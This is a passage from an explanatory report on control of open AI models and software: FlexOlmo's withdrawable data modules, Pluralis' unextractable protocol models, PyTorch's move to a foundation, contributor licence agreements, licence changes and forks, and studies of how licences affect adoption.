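5. If an owner withdraws, whoever runs the model deletes that owner's module and routing vector. The rest works without retraining.

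The frozen layers in the second step make the merger possible. Each owner trains beside the same public module, so the private modules learn to work with it and, indirectly, with each other. In a smaller test with four modules, the model averaged 46.7 points with this method and 38.8 when the owners trained without the shared public module.

The full model has the public module and seven others, each trained on one type of text. Shi and colleagues compared it with the public model alone and with each of the seven run separately.

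| Test | Public model alone | Best of the seven run separately | All eight modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 53.1 | 48.5 |
| Programming | 1.1 | 21.0 | 17.2 |
| Writing news | 76.0 | 77.7 | 80.7 |
| Writing poems | 47.8 | 67.5 | 62.2 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 55.9 | 56.5 | 60.4 |
| Average of all 31 tasks | 42.4 | 41.8 | 52.4 |

The paper's abstract reports an average improvement of 41% over the public model, but the averages in the table rise by only about 24%. The gain is still large, and no single module comes close to it. When Shi and colleagues removed the news module, the model got worse at writing news and changed little on other tasks. An owner can therefore leave without ruining the model for everyone else, but for the same reason, a threat to leave matters only to people who need that owner's subject.

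Keeping the data apart lowers performance less than one might expect. In the four-module test, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8 after some extra tuning of the router. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained on the pooled data scored 46.3 with the same computing and 51.5 with twice as much. But running FlexOlmo takes more computing than running the public model, because it uses 20 billion parameters for each token instead of 7 billion.

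Most of the "private" datasets in FlexOlmo's tests were public text standing in for closed collections, so the tests show that the method works but not that hospitals or publishers will join. The Danish Foundation Models project has since adopted FlexOlmo's design to combine the expertise of Danish institutions without pooling their sensitive data, according to AI2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026).

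### What an owner cannot take back from FlexOlmo

Sharing a module reveals some information about the data used to train it. Shi and colleagues tried to extract documents from the mathematics module by giving the model the first 32 tokens of a document and checking whether it continued with nearly the same text. They recovered 1.6% of 10,000 documents from the module alone and 0.7% from the merged model. The rate was 0.1% for a model that was not trained on the mathematics data, since some text is easy to guess. These rates may be acceptable for textbooks but not for helpline conversations. Shi and colleagues advise owners of sensitive data to use differential privacy, a method that mathematically limits how much a model can reveal about any one record.

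Removal is also less clean if developers tune the merged model. The extra router training adjusts all the routing vectors together, using public documents that resemble each owner's data. If one owner then leaves, the remaining vectors still carry slight traces of that owner's presence. *MetaMoE* (Jiang, Chen and Pan, 2026) got better results than FlexOlmo, partly by tuning the modules themselves together on such documents, which probably makes removing an owner's contribution cleanly even harder.

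Public release is the larger problem. On the download page for the public model, *Flex-public-7B-1T*, AI2 promises that contributors can deactivate their data at any time, but they can do so only if the person running the model cooperates. AI2 published six of the seven specialised modules, and anyone who downloaded them can keep using them whatever the owner later decides.

In *FlexMoRE*, Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) show how freely outsiders can work with published modules. They compressed the six modules into small add-ons for the public one without retraining. Their version had less than a third of the parameters of the equivalent FlexOlmo model and scored slightly higher (47.2 against 45.5). They had to leave out the seventh module, on educational text, because AI2 never released it.

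Owners keep control only as long as someone they trust holds the weights. The helpline could let the Plumbline group run its module on the group's own server, where the group could switch it off for all users at once. But a company that wanted to use the module would have to send the group its test conversations, and few AI companies would do that with an unreleased model. This arrangement would give the helpline a real right to withdraw, but it would also drive away many of the users the helpline hoped to help.

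### How to split a model so that nobody can copy it

Pluralis Research, which trains models over the internet, wants to let people pool their computers without any of them getting the finished model. *A Third Path*, by Pluralis' founder, criticizes open-source AI for depending on rich companies to give weights away. Contributors could pay for training themselves if they earned money from the model afterwards, but nobody has to pay for a model that anyone can download. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage et al., 2026) therefore proposes keeping the code and data open while never having the complete weights in one place.

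The design builds on a common way of splitting up large models. Developers divide the layers into consecutive stages and put each stage on a different machine, which passes its results to the machine running the next stage. Several machines hold copies of each stage in case one drops out. A contributor with one machine sees only one stage, which doesn't work without the others.

An attacker could get around this by leaving and rejoining under new names until they had held every stage. Long and colleagues call this a piecewise Sybil attack, after the general term for attacks that use fake identities. Suppose an attacker owns ten of the thousand machines available to a model with ten stages and five copies of each stage. By Long and colleagues' formulas, the attacker would have a more than 90% chance of collecting the whole model after 100 random reassignments.

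To prevent this, neighbouring stages regularly change the form in which they exchange results. Let *V* be the last weight matrix of one stage and *U* the first of the next. For each change, the first stage's machine draws a random invertible matrix *T*, replaces *V* with *VT*, and sends *T* to its neighbour, which replaces *U* with *T*⁻¹*U*. Both then delete *T*. The model still gives the same answers, because *VTT*⁻¹*U* equals *VU*. But a copy of the first stage taken before a change doesn't work with a copy of the second taken after it. To join them, an attacker would need the product of all the matrices *T* used in between, and the machines have deleted those matrices.

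In transformers, the standard design for language models, connections that carry data past each layer tie every stage to the stages before and after it. The attacker would have to capture all the stages within three consecutive changes. If the machines changed the weights every 30 seconds for a month, the attacker in the example would have less than a 0.1% chance of success. The formulas assume that most participants are honest and that no attacker has a large share of the machines.

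Long and colleagues also tested what an attacker could do with stages that do not fit together. They scrambled the layers of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, then retrained it. Reaching a set level of performance took at least 60% of the computing needed to train a model from scratch. An attacker could instead work out the missing matrices by observing how the stages processed exactly the same input at two different times. Long and colleagues consider this attack impractical and easy to block.

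The method barely affected performance. After 10,000 changes, models with 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters predicted text as well as before, and small GPT-2 models trained with the method did as well as those trained without it. The changes added about 1.6% to training time and 3% to response time. But Long and colleagues ran these experiments as simulations on a single machine, without real attackers or real network delays.

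### What Pluralis has shown over the internet

Pluralis has separately shown that strangers can train a split model together. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a public run that trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. Contributors supplied 330 machines, most with consumer graphics cards, which joined the run a total of 669 times and left 607 times. The system was 63% as efficient as a data centre, and the model learned almost as well as one trained in the usual way. In September 2026, Pluralis trained a model with 13 billion parameters on only 62 billion tokens as a systems test, according to its *What is Agora?*.

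These runs don't show that a community can keep a model away from its organiser. Avraham and colleagues present the changing weights as an extension of their system. Pluralis also ran the services that saved copies of the model's state, and it controlled admission through a single gatekeeper program. A dashboard that Pluralis published partway through the 8.6-billion-parameter run showed the company supplying 92% of the computing power and contributors 8%. The mathematics of the unextractable design doesn't protect against a participant with that large a share.

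If the design worked as intended, a company could pay to use the model or contribute machines, but could not download it, retrain it privately or run it alone. The same limits would apply to universities, hobbyists and the contributors themselves, and the model would not meet the Open Source AI Definition. A company could still collect the model's answers and train an imitation on them. The scheme depends on the model never being released publicly, because contributors would lose control of it if it were.

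Contributors would also lose the power to fork, because the pieces they took with them would no longer work together. A share of the income would not give them control either. Whoever writes the rules for admission, prices and updates would govern the model, so contributors would need votes on those rules to have a say.

Safety researchers would have less access too. The Plumbline group could send test conversations to an unextractable model and grade the answers, but could not examine its weights for signs of hidden deception. Long and colleagues acknowledge that their design prevents such inspection and could help people run harmful services that nobody can shut down. They suggest that a varied group of participants monitor the model, enforce rules on its use and publish continuous measurements for outsiders to check.

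## What happens when control of a project changes hands?

Companies sometimes hand a project they control to a neutral foundation, or do the reverse and tighten the terms on a project that outsiders helped to build. Economists use the theory of hold-up to explain why both moves affect how much other people are willing to put into the project.

### Why firms avoid investing in a project that another firm controls

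Suppose a chip company wants its processors to run PyTorch, the software most AI researchers use to build and train neural networks. It would have to spend $2 million on code to connect the two, which would have no other use. The company would earn $5 million if PyTorch's owner kept supporting the chip, but nothing if the owner dropped support or redesigned PyTorch in a way that broke the connection.

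A contract can't fully protect the company, because nobody knows how AI will develop or what changes the owner will want. Once the company has spent the money, the owner can also demand something in return for continued support. A company that anticipates this will invest only if it puts the chance of lasting support above 40%, since $2 million is 40% of $5 million. Otherwise, useful software doesn't get written. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart set out the general theory in 1986, and Hart and John Moore developed it in 1990.

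In *Igniting Innovation*, Yue and Nagle (2025) apply the theory to open source and argue that the danger depends on how a firm uses a project. A firm that builds a shopping app with PyTorch relies on PyTorch's standard commands, which the owner is unlikely to change much because everyone uses them. Even if the firm and the owner fall out, the licence lets the firm keep using the software. The chip company relies on code written only for its chip. It could fork PyTorch and maintain that code itself, but its customers want the version everyone else runs.

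Hold-up theory predicts that when one company gives up control, chip makers will contribute more and firms that only use the software will change little. The former owner will contribute less because it has less say over what its work leads to. That loss can be serious. *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-Hosted Open Source Software Projects* (Osborne, Ye and colleagues, 2024) examined PyTorch, Google's rival TensorFlow and Hugging Face's Transformers library while each was under a single company, and found that the host companies had written about 80% of the code changes. Under hold-up theory, control should therefore go to whoever's effort adds the most value, so sharing it isn't always best.

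### What Yue and Nagle measured at PyTorch

PyTorch offers an unusually clean test because control rights changed while its permissive BSD licence kept access rights the same. Meta developed and controlled PyTorch until September 2022, then moved it to a new PyTorch Foundation within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Meta announced that AMD, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Nvidia would join it on the new foundation's board.

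Yue and Nagle collected the public record of code changes from April 2020 to September 2023, which covered 4,138 people. They used email addresses and online profiles to identify employers, and checked the most active people by hand. They placed 1,402 at Meta and 569 at other companies. The remaining 2,167 came from universities or had no known employer.

They then recorded who contributed each month and divided the months into three periods. The middle period, April to September 2022, was a transition in which Meta was already discussing the move privately with a few companies. They estimated the effect of the move using difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period, so that anything affecting both groups equally cancels out.

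The table shows the share of each group that was active in an average month, calculated from Yue and Nagle's regression results. Each group includes everyone who contributed at any time in the three and a half years, so new arrivals raise the later figures.

| Group | Before | Transition | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees of chip makers | 9.9% | 18.0% | 20.2% |
| Employees of other outside companies | 12.0% | 12.1% | 10.7% |
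| All outside companies | 11.2% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| Meta employees | 12.1% | 15.8% | 12.4% |
| People with no known company | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.4% |

Yue and Nagle report that outside companies' participation rose by about 25%, but they divide the increase by the later figure. Measured from the starting level, as is usual, it rose by about 35%. They also report a 47% increase for chip makers, whose participation in fact roughly doubled.

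The result for chip makers is statistically significant whether Yue and Nagle compare them with unaffiliated contributors or with other companies. The lasting rise for outside companies as a whole is not statistically significant, because app developers and cloud providers contributed slightly less than before and the figures vary a lot from firm to firm.

Google, Intel and Apple increased their contributions the most. Yue and Nagle count Google as a chip maker because nearly all its contributions helped PyTorch run on Google's own AI chips. Nvidia contributed less after the move, even though it had joined the board. Yue and Nagle suggest that Nvidia had little to fear from Meta even before the move, since so many PyTorch users already owned Nvidia chips.

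Meta's participation fell sharply from its peak during the transition, but only to about where it had started. Compared with unaffiliated contributors, Meta's drop is not statistically significant over the full period, but it is if the analysis starts one month later. Meta's circumstances also changed when it announced about 11,000 job cuts in November 2022. Across the whole project, the gain from outside firms and the drop at Meta nearly cancelled out, and total activity barely changed.

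OpenAI released ChatGPT two months after PyTorch's move, which could have drawn chip makers into AI software anyway. To check this, Yue and Nagle looked at outside companies' work on TensorFlow, which stayed with Google. Chip makers gained about 11.5 percentage points relative to other companies at PyTorch. At TensorFlow they gained only 1.8 points, which is small enough to be chance. A general rush into AI would probably have shown up in both projects.

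### How much control did Meta give up?

Yue and Nagle describe the move as ending Meta's power to set PyTorch's direction alone. The change seems to have been slower, because the Linux Foundation's *The PyTorch Foundation Charter* (2022) gave Meta 1.2 times as many votes as all other board members combined for the first year. The last column applies the rules to a board with five other companies, as at the launch, though the board later grew.

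| Period | Meta's votes | Example with five other companies |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 to September 2023 | 1.2 times all the others | 6 of 11 |
| September 2023 to September 2024 | No special rule | 1 of 6 |
| September 2024 to September 2025 | 0.8 times all the others | 4 of 9 |
| From September 2025 | One | 1 of 6 |

The second row looks like a drafting mistake, because under it Meta would lose its extra votes for a year and then regain most of them. The Linux Foundation's amended *The PyTorch Foundation Charter* (2025) keeps the same wording. However that row is read, Meta held a majority for almost all of the twelve months that Yue and Nagle treat as the period after it gave up control. It could pass ordinary decisions by itself and block any change to the charter, since changes require two thirds of the votes.

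The charter lets the board set the budget, run the marketing and oversee use of the PyTorch name, but gives it no say over the software's licence or the rules for contributing code. The board's only direct power over the technical side is to replace the lead maintainer, which requires a four-fifths vote. Board meetings are private unless the board decides otherwise.

PyTorch's maintainers make its technical decisions. The project reserves no maintainer positions for companies, so that nobody can "buy their way into" the technical leadership, and maintainers who change jobs keep their role. Many of the maintainers worked for Meta, though, and Meta's own products ran on the newest PyTorch code. According to Yue and Nagle, only Meta employees could merge changes as late as July 2024. An archived PyTorch page explains that outside maintainers could post a comment asking for an approved change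 to be merged, and a Facebook employee on call would merge it after a cursory review.

Outsiders may now have more direct power. In May 2026 PyTorch (2026) published rules for new maintainers of its build and testing systems. A candidate needs at least six accepted changes in that area, one of them in the past six months. Current maintainers then vote on adding the candidate to a file of merge rules. An independent programmer can qualify, though it is much easier for someone whose employer pays for the time.

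Board seats still go mainly to companies. The charter in the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Participation Agreement*, as amended in January 2026, gives each company at the top membership level its own seat. Companies at the second level share one seat for every three members, and those at the third share one for every ten, up to three seats. The board may also choose to admit one representative of the non-profit members.

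The closest thing to a seat for contributors is held by the chair of the Technical Advisory Council. Each main project in the foundation appoints one member of this council, but so does every top-level company. In February 2026 the chair was the chief technology officer of Lightning AI, according to the PyTorch Foundation (2026). By then the foundation had 33 member organisations and hosted three more AI projects, vLLM, DeepSpeed and Ray.

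Control of PyTorch moved from one company to several companies and a group of expert maintainers. Ordinary contributors gained no vote, but they did gain some protection because the Linux Foundation took over the PyTorch trademark. Meta can still build a closed product from the code, as the BSD licence allows, but it can't take back the name and leave everyone else to continue the project under a new one.

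### Did less fear of Meta bring the chip makers in?

Meta's early majority doesn't rule out hold-up as the explanation. Chip makers plan several years ahead, and under the charter Meta's extra votes would end. Linux Foundation staff also told Yue and Nagle that support for different chips was among the concerns companies brought to the board. The charter may keep the board out of technical management, but maintainers would find it awkward to drop support for a chip after the companies that fund the foundation objected.

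The timing is harder to explain, because most of the increase came during the transition, before the public knew about the move. Only companies that Meta or the Linux Foundation had approached could have been reacting to it, and Yue and Nagle have no record of which ones those were. The most likely candidates are the founding board members, but the later increase came mainly from chip makers outside the founding board, including Intel, which joined in October 2023, and Apple, which is not listed as a member. Some of these companies may have been acting on plans they had made independently of the move. Apple, for example, was adding PyTorch support for its new Mac processors in 2022.

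Chip makers might also have moved money from TensorFlow to PyTorch as their customers switched. Yue and Nagle reply that only 29 people contributed to both projects, and that other companies cut their TensorFlow work without doing more on PyTorch. This answers only part of the objection, because a company can shift its budget without reassigning the same engineers, and chip makers have a special reason to follow their customers.

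Yue and Nagle also tested whether chip makers had simply filled gaps that Meta left. They divided the code into 158 areas and compared the six months before the transition with the six months after. Outside companies tended to do less in the areas where Meta did less, so they weren't replacing Meta's engineers.

Chip makers almost certainly did much more work on PyTorch from 2022 onward. The move to a foundation is a reasonable explanation for some of the increase, but a study of one project with no unaffected comparison group can't show how much. Yue and Nagle's paper is a draft, and Nagle's research group receives money from the Linux Foundation, which they say had no role in the study.

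### Why companies donate AI software

Companies that give up control usually expect something in return. In *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence*, Osborne (2024) examined 43 AI projects that companies and other organisations donated to the Linux Foundation between 2018 and 2022. He read their pitches and announcements, surveyed the maintainers of 16 projects, and interviewed ten maintainers and two foundation employees.

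| Reason for donating | Maintainers who called it important |
|---|---|
| Attracting new contributors | 100% |
| Increasing adoption | 88% |
| Getting the foundation's help, such as marketing | 87% |
| Moving to open governance | 81% |
| Improving the company's reputation | 75% |
| Speeding up development | 69% |
| Influencing industry standards | 63% |

The answers support hold-up theory from the donor's side. The maintainer of Ludwig, a machine-learning tool that began at Uber, said other companies prefer not to contribute to a project started by a possible competitor. The consultancy behind Kedro, a tool for organising data-science code, heard similar worries from clients, who asked what would happen if its team disappeared and feared that nobody would maintain the code.

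Some donations had more personal motives. Ludwig's maintainer was leaving Uber after a reorganisation and wanted the project, which he called his "baby", to survive. Developers had made the decision to donate in 38% of the survey responses, and managers in 44%. A contributor can therefore sometimes persuade their employer to give up control, especially if the project no longer matters much to the business.

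Donating a project doesn't guarantee outside help. Kedro's maintainers had to reject outside code that wasn't good enough, and Ludwig's maintainer said that training new contributors takes time and money. Another interviewee said that the original inventors still drive every project and that open governance mainly adds feedback from more people. The study may miss donations that went badly, because it reports the views of maintainers who chose to answer and Osborne was a Linux Foundation contractor at the time.

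No PyTorch maintainer answered the survey, but people from other projects speculated about Meta's motives. Several thought Meta wanted to make PyTorch the industry standard and eliminate TensorFlow. One said Google would struggle to compete with a tool backed by so many large companies, especially since Google itself had joined the board. If they were right, Meta gave up formal control to gain influence over the whole field, and its engineers could keep shaping the software everyone used.

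Companies can also draw people to a project without any change of control. Haese and Peukert tracked 13,740 AI projects on GitHub and found that contributions from outsiders rose after a new company joined and stayed higher for the following year. This happened in both community-led and company-led projects, which is evidence against the fear that companies drive volunteers away. But companies probably choose projects that are already growing, so some of the increase might have happened without them.

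In December 2025 the Linux Foundation launched the Agentic AI Foundation to do for AI agents what the PyTorch Foundation does for training software. Anthropic donated the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other programs and data. OpenAI donated AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents, and the payments company Block donated an agent called goose. Shared control suits connection standards because a firm that has built hundreds of connectors for its products would lose a great deal if a competitor could change the standard at will.

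Foundations have so far mostly taken in software. When Osborne wrote in 2024, no company had handed a trained model to a neutral foundation for open governance. One likely reason is that each new version is expensive to train.

### How a CLA lets one owner change the terms

Control can also become more concentrated. Suppose a start-up offers to hire two of the volunteers behind Plumbline, the imaginary testing tool, if the group transfers the name and repository to it. The tool stays under the AGPL, so the volunteers expect companies will have to share their improvements. The start-up also asks every contributor to sign a contributor licence agreement (CLA), which lets the start-up license their code on any terms.

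An AI company then wants to put Plumbline into a closed product. The AGPL doesn't allow that, so the company pays the start-up for a separate licence without the sharing requirement. This is called dual licensing, or selling exceptions. The volunteers can't stop the sale and have no right to a share of the money. None of them can offer the same deal, because each owns only the code they wrote.

In a talk reported in *The exploitation paradox in open source* (Brockmeier, 2026), open-source licensing lawyer Richard Fontana described this imbalance. Anyone may use the rights in the GPL, but only one party may also sell the code on closed terms. Fontana added that businesses often choose the AGPL for this purpose. The stricter the public licence, the more companies will pay to avoid it. Contributors should therefore also read the CLA before assuming that an AGPL notice protects them.

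Dual licensing has a reasonable defence. The fees can pay developers to maintain software that everyone else gets free, and a company that objects to copyleft at least contributes money. Contributors may think this a fair exchange if they know about it before they sign. They can also ask for a less one-sided CLA, such as one in which the owner promises always to offer their contributions under an open-source licence.

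A CLA also allows the owner to abandon the open licence for future versions. The usual reason is competition from cloud companies, which can run a start-up's software as a service, often better than the start-up can. The start-up then switches to a source-available licence, which lets anyone read the code but forbids some uses. Whether it needs the contributors' agreement depends on the old licence and on whether they signed a CLA.

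| Existing licence | CLA with broad rights? | Can the owner close future versions alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | No | Yes, if it keeps the required notices |
| Copyleft | No | No, it needs every copyright holder's consent or must replace their code |
| Copyleft | Yes | Yes, and it can sell exceptions as well |

The owner of a permissively licensed project can close the code, as any outsider can. Refusing to sign a CLA therefore protects contributors only if the project is under copyleft. Under a permissive license, their protection depends on who holds the project's name and repository.

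### When contributors fork after a licence change

Contributors who object to a licence change can fork the last open version. In 2023, HashiCorp changed the licence of Terraform, its widely used tool for setting up cloud servers. It moved from the Mozilla Public License, a mild form of copyleft, to the Business Source License. Fontana summarised the new licence as allowing use but not in production, with each version becoming open source after several years. HashiCorp's own terms were less strict and mainly barred competing products. Developers and rival companies forked the old version as OpenTofu, which then joined the Linux Foundation.

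The database company Redis made a similar change in March 2024. Its software had been under the permissive BSD licence, so the company could close later versions without a CLA. Within days, several of the software's maintainers started a fork called Valkey, hosted by the Linux Foundation and supported by Amazon, Google and Oracle. A year later, Redis added the AGPL as a licence option, which made its new version open source again. Haese and Peukert mention a similar split over the search engine Elasticsearch, whose owner changed its licence in 2021.

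Each of these forks had help that most projects could not count on, from large companies that already depended on the software, had engineers who understood it, and stood to lose money under the new terms. Fontana argues that in most other cases a fork takes too many resources to be realistic, and increasingly so. The companies that rescue a fork also gain a large say in it. Valkey's contributors escaped control by one company, but their project now depends a good deal on several much bigger ones.

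A smaller change can give contributors less reason to fork, as with Open WebUI, a popular program for chatting with AI models. In April 2025 its owner added a condition to its BSD-style licence that stops most organisations with more than 50 users from removing the Open WebUI name and logo without permission. The owner also began requiring contributors to sign a CLA. Most users could carry on as before. But companies that had been selling the program under their own brand now had to negotiate with the owner for permission, which volunteers who had contributed code had no right to grant.

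Fontana thinks better licences won't solve this problem, and proposes adding new freedoms to the traditional ones. People who depend on a project would ideally have some way to take part in governing it, and a practical right to leave and compete with it. A reader of Brockmeier's report objected strongly to giving users a role in governance. The reader wrote that maintainers already burn out under demands from users who feel entitled to their time, and that maintainers' goals may be completely at odds with what those users want. Another reader added that a project must be able to turn people away to defend itself against careless or malicious work.

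The objections are convincing for a company that only uses a library, but weaker for someone who has written part of it. A project could meet both concerns by giving votes to people with a record of accepted work, as PyTorch does for its maintainers, and letting them vote on the project's name and licence too. PyTorch's maintainers do not control its name, and a company with a board seat has more say over it than a programmer who has contributed for years.

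## Do restrictive terms reduce adoption?

Restrictive terms deter some companies, and several companies publish rules against particular licences. How many users a project loses overall is much harder to estimate, because projects that choose restrictive terms differ from others in ways that also affect their popularity. With AI models, quality, price and size seem to matter more than the licence, as long as the licence allows the company to use the model at all.

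### What a licence can cost a company

A company that uses outside code has to find out what the licence demands and takes on some risk. Suppose Plumbline, the imaginary testing tool, would save a company $50,000, and a legal review of its AGPL licence would cost $10,000. The lawyers estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance that an engineer will mix Plumbline's code into the company's main product, which would oblige the company to publish the product's source. If that source is worth $1 billion, the expected loss is $100,000, and the company should refuse the tool. A company whose source is worth $10 million has an expected loss of only $1,000 and should accept it.

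Familiar licences are faster to review, since a lawyer who has approved one can approve it again in minutes. According to *Structuring license permissiveness from pairwise comparisons* (2026), 11 licences cover 90% of the 637,980 licensed models on Hugging Face. A company can clear those 11 in advance. A new licence, such as one that requires safety work, needs its own review at every company that considers it. *Beyond Release* (2025) warns that customised licences are also hard for people with little legal experience to understand.

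Even when a model is labelled as permissively licensed, a careful company may still have to ask the publisher what it has permission to do, because the required licence text is often missing. Jewitt (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, audited 6,664 models and found that 95.8% lacked the full text that permissive licences require. Only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice.

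Some developers avoid restricted material because they cannot tell whether its terms would bind their own release. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) describes a model that draws conclusions from medical articles. In one stage of training, its developer produced two versions, one trained on all the articles and one trained without the 1,226 that had non-commercial, share-alike or other limiting terms, or no stated licence. No court had said that such articles had to be left out, but the law on publishing weights trained on them seemed unsettled, so the developer released only the second version.

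### Google's ban on the AGPL

Google's *AGPL Policy* forbids employees from using AGPL code. They may not add it to the company's main code repository or use it in a product. They also need explicit permission from Google's open-source office to install an AGPL program on a work computer or phone.

Google maintains what it calls an "aggressively-broad ban" on AGPL software, which covers even uses that would create no duty to share source code. Its stated reasons are that the AGPL's network clause could apply to online services such as Search, Gmail, Maps and YouTube, and that the company's code is so interconnected that one engineer's mistake could affect a core product.

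Google is less strict about other copyleft licences. It lets its engineers keep some changes to such code private, as long as the company does not distribute software containing it. A company that mostly runs programs on its own servers can accept that condition. The difference suggests that Google is deterred by the prospect of having to publish its own source code, not by copyleft in general.

Google's AGPL policy goes further than the licence. It states that anything linked to AGPL code must also be under the AGPL, and that the source of a dependent service must be "released to the world". The licence's network clause covers only modified versions and requires that the source be offered only to the service's users. The effect on linked code is disputed.

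DeVault (2020), in *The falsehoods of anti-AGPL propaganda*, argues that Google publishes such misconceptions on purpose, so that developers will choose other licences and Google will have more code to use without obligations. DeVault infers this motive from Google's interests and from its decision to make an internal rule public. The reasons given in the policy are enough to explain the ban, but a public warning from Google could discourage others from using the AGPL whatever Google intended. Google's influence has also extended to developers outside the company. In 2008, Asay, in *Google’s Festering Problem with the AGPL*, criticised Google for refusing to host AGPL projects on Google Code, its public site for sharing software.

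Other companies have similar rules with more room for exceptions. Yahoo's *The AGPL license* tells engineers to assume they should not use AGPL code, but says the company has approved a few uses. Power Home Remodeling's *The AGPL license* asks engineers to keep AGPL code out of the company's products unless they have an exception. The Build calls Google's ban rational for Google but "a terrible template for everyone else". The arithmetic above supports this, since most companies have far less secret code to lose. But a ban takes less work than judging every request, so a small legal team may prefer it.

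When a company bans a licence, the project loses that company's engineers as users and possible contributors. A project with a single owner can sell the company a licence with different terms, and Google notes that it has alternative licences for some AGPL code. Plumbline's volunteers could not easily offer such a licence without a CLA.

### What studies of software projects found

Some companies ban copyleft code, but this doesn't prove that copyleft projects have fewer users or contributors overall. Researchers have compared projects under different licences since the 2000s, and their results depend a good deal on what they counted.

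Stewart, Ammeter and Maruping (2006) studied user interest and development activity in 138 projects listed on Freshmeat, a directory of open-source software. Users were most attracted to projects that combined a less restrictive licence with a non-commercial sponsor, such as a university. A trusted sponsor may give people some of the reassurance that copyleft offers. If so, a project run by a respected non-profit needs a restrictive licence less than one owned by a company does.

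In *Determinants of Open Source Software Project Success*, Subramaniam, Sen and Nelson (2009) followed projects over time and found that restrictive licences were associated with less interest from developers but more interest from users who didn't program. This makes sense because someone who only runs a program doesn't have to meet the conditions for distributing a modified version.

In *Impact of license choice on open source software development activity*, Colazo and Fang (2009) found that the copyleft projects they studied had more developers and more coding activity. This finding is more favourable to copyleft than the others, but they can all be true. A copyleft project may put off many developers who want to use its code elsewhere, while attracting a smaller number who want to work on it and don't want a company to make the resulting code proprietary.

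Reuse is the outcome closest to adoption. In *Effects of Open Source License Choice on Software Reuse* (2012), Brewer examined 9,570 packages in Fedora, a version of the Linux operating system, counting how many other packages each one used and how many used it. Packages under permissive licences were generally more likely to be reused, while those under restrictive licences reused more outside components. Some categories of software didn't fit this pattern. Part of the pattern follows from the licence terms, because a GPL program can include MIT code, but an MIT library can't include GPL code and stay purely MIT.

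The largest recent study looks at projects that changed their licence. *The Prevalence and Impact of Licenses in Open Software Projects* (Jahanshahi, Vasilescu and Mockus, 2026) starts with 131 million projects, 83% of which had no licence, and narrows them to about 23,600 that had switched between permissive and restrictive terms. For each project, it compares the year after the first licence was adopted with the year after the latest one was. This controls for differences between projects that stay the same over time, such as the problem the software solves.

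Projects that loosened their terms had about 10% higher odds of gaining downstream projects (other projects that use their code) than projects that tightened them. The effects on development varied by programming language:

| Language | Outcome after loosening, compared with tightening |
|---|---|
| C and C++ | 23% lower odds of more code changes, 5% lower odds of more authors |
| Python | About twice the odds of more files, 5% higher odds of more active months |
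| Go | 8% higher odds of more authors |

C and C++ programmers have long favoured copyleft, so some may lose interest when a project drops it. Python programmers mostly use permissive licences and may welcome the change. If these patterns hold for AI, loosening the terms of a Python-based AI project should get a better response than loosening those of a C project.

Jahanshahi and colleagues compare loosening a licence with tightening it, but don't compare either with leaving it unchanged. The 10% could therefore mean that looser terms attract users, that tighter terms drive them away, or both. Their statistical model explains only 2% to 9% of the variation in each outcome. Their "restrictive" group also includes Creative Commons licences that require little more than credit. A project may change its licence because its circumstances are already changing, for example when a company offers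 to adopt it if it drops the GPL.

### How the choice of licence distorts the comparison

In *The Scope of Open Source Licensing* (2005), Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole examined why projects choose restrictive terms. In their account, a project's founder has to consider what will attract contributors, who may fear that a company will take the code, add a closed improvement and draw users away from the open version. Copyleft reduces that fear but makes the project less useful to anyone who wants to build a product from it.

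A project that many programmers already want to join can attract contributors under a permissive licence, because they gain experience, a reputation and a tool they need, even if a company also profits. A project that offers them less may need copyleft to persuade them that their work will remain open. Lerner and Tirole therefore expected restrictive terms to be more common in projects that had little appeal to developers.

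Lerner and Tirole tested this on nearly 40,000 projects from SourceForge, then the main site for hosting open-source software. Restrictive licences were more common among games and other programs for end users, and less common among tools for developers and programs for commercial operating systems. Projects with unrestrictive licences attracted more contributors, but by Lerner and Tirole's reasoning, some of those projects would have attracted more contributors under any licence.

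A simple example shows how large this bias can be. Suppose there are 100 programming libraries, each reused by 100 other packages, and 100 games, each reused by 10. The licence has no effect on reuse. But 80 of the libraries and only 20 of the games are permissive:

- The permissive projects average (80 × 100 + 20 × 10) ÷ 100 = 82 reuses.
- The copyleft projects average (20 × 100 + 80 × 10) ÷ 100 = 28 reuses.

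Permissive code appears to be reused almost three times as much, purely because libraries are more useful to other programmers than games are. The Fedora study partly addressed this by dividing packages into categories, which revealed the exceptions.

A simple comparison can also underestimate how much copyleft reduces adoption. Contributors have the most reason to insist on copyleft when their code is valuable enough for a company to take, so strong projects may be more likely to choose it.

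### GCC, LLVM and Linux

GCC, the GNU project's compiler, is one of the best-known copyleft projects. It turns source code into programs that a computer can run, and for years it was the standard compiler on free operating systems. Because of its licence, GCC gained code that companies would have preferred to keep proprietary. The computer company NeXT, for instance, wanted to release its support for the Objective-C language in closed form, but had to publish the code because it was built on GCC.

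LLVM began as a research project at the University of Illinois in 2000 and had a permissive licence. Apple hired its main author, Chris Lattner, in 2005 and paid for much of its development, partly to avoid the GPL. When GCC moved to version 3 of the GPL in 2007, Apple kept using the last GCC release under the older terms until LLVM could replace it. Other companies also found LLVM easy to build into closed products, including compilers for their own chips.

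The licence was only one of LLVM's advantages. Its developers had designed it as a set of separate libraries, so a company could take the part it needed. GCC was much harder to divide, and Richard Stallman had resisted changes that would let closed programs use its internal output, because he feared that companies would attach closed components to GCC and not share them. This was contributor control through technical design, and it also made GCC less useful to researchers and developers of free programming tools. In 2005 Lattner offered to bring LLVM into GCC and assign its copyright to the Free Software Foundation, but Stallman later said that he had missed the offer.

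Linux spread among companies under the GPL. Linus Torvalds's first licence, in 1991, barred anyone from charging to distribute it, and his switch to the GPL the following year let businesses sell it. Linux's early growth thus followed a loosening of its terms, although the GPL is a copyleft licence. IBM said it would spend $1 billion on Linux in 2001, and Google later based Android on it.

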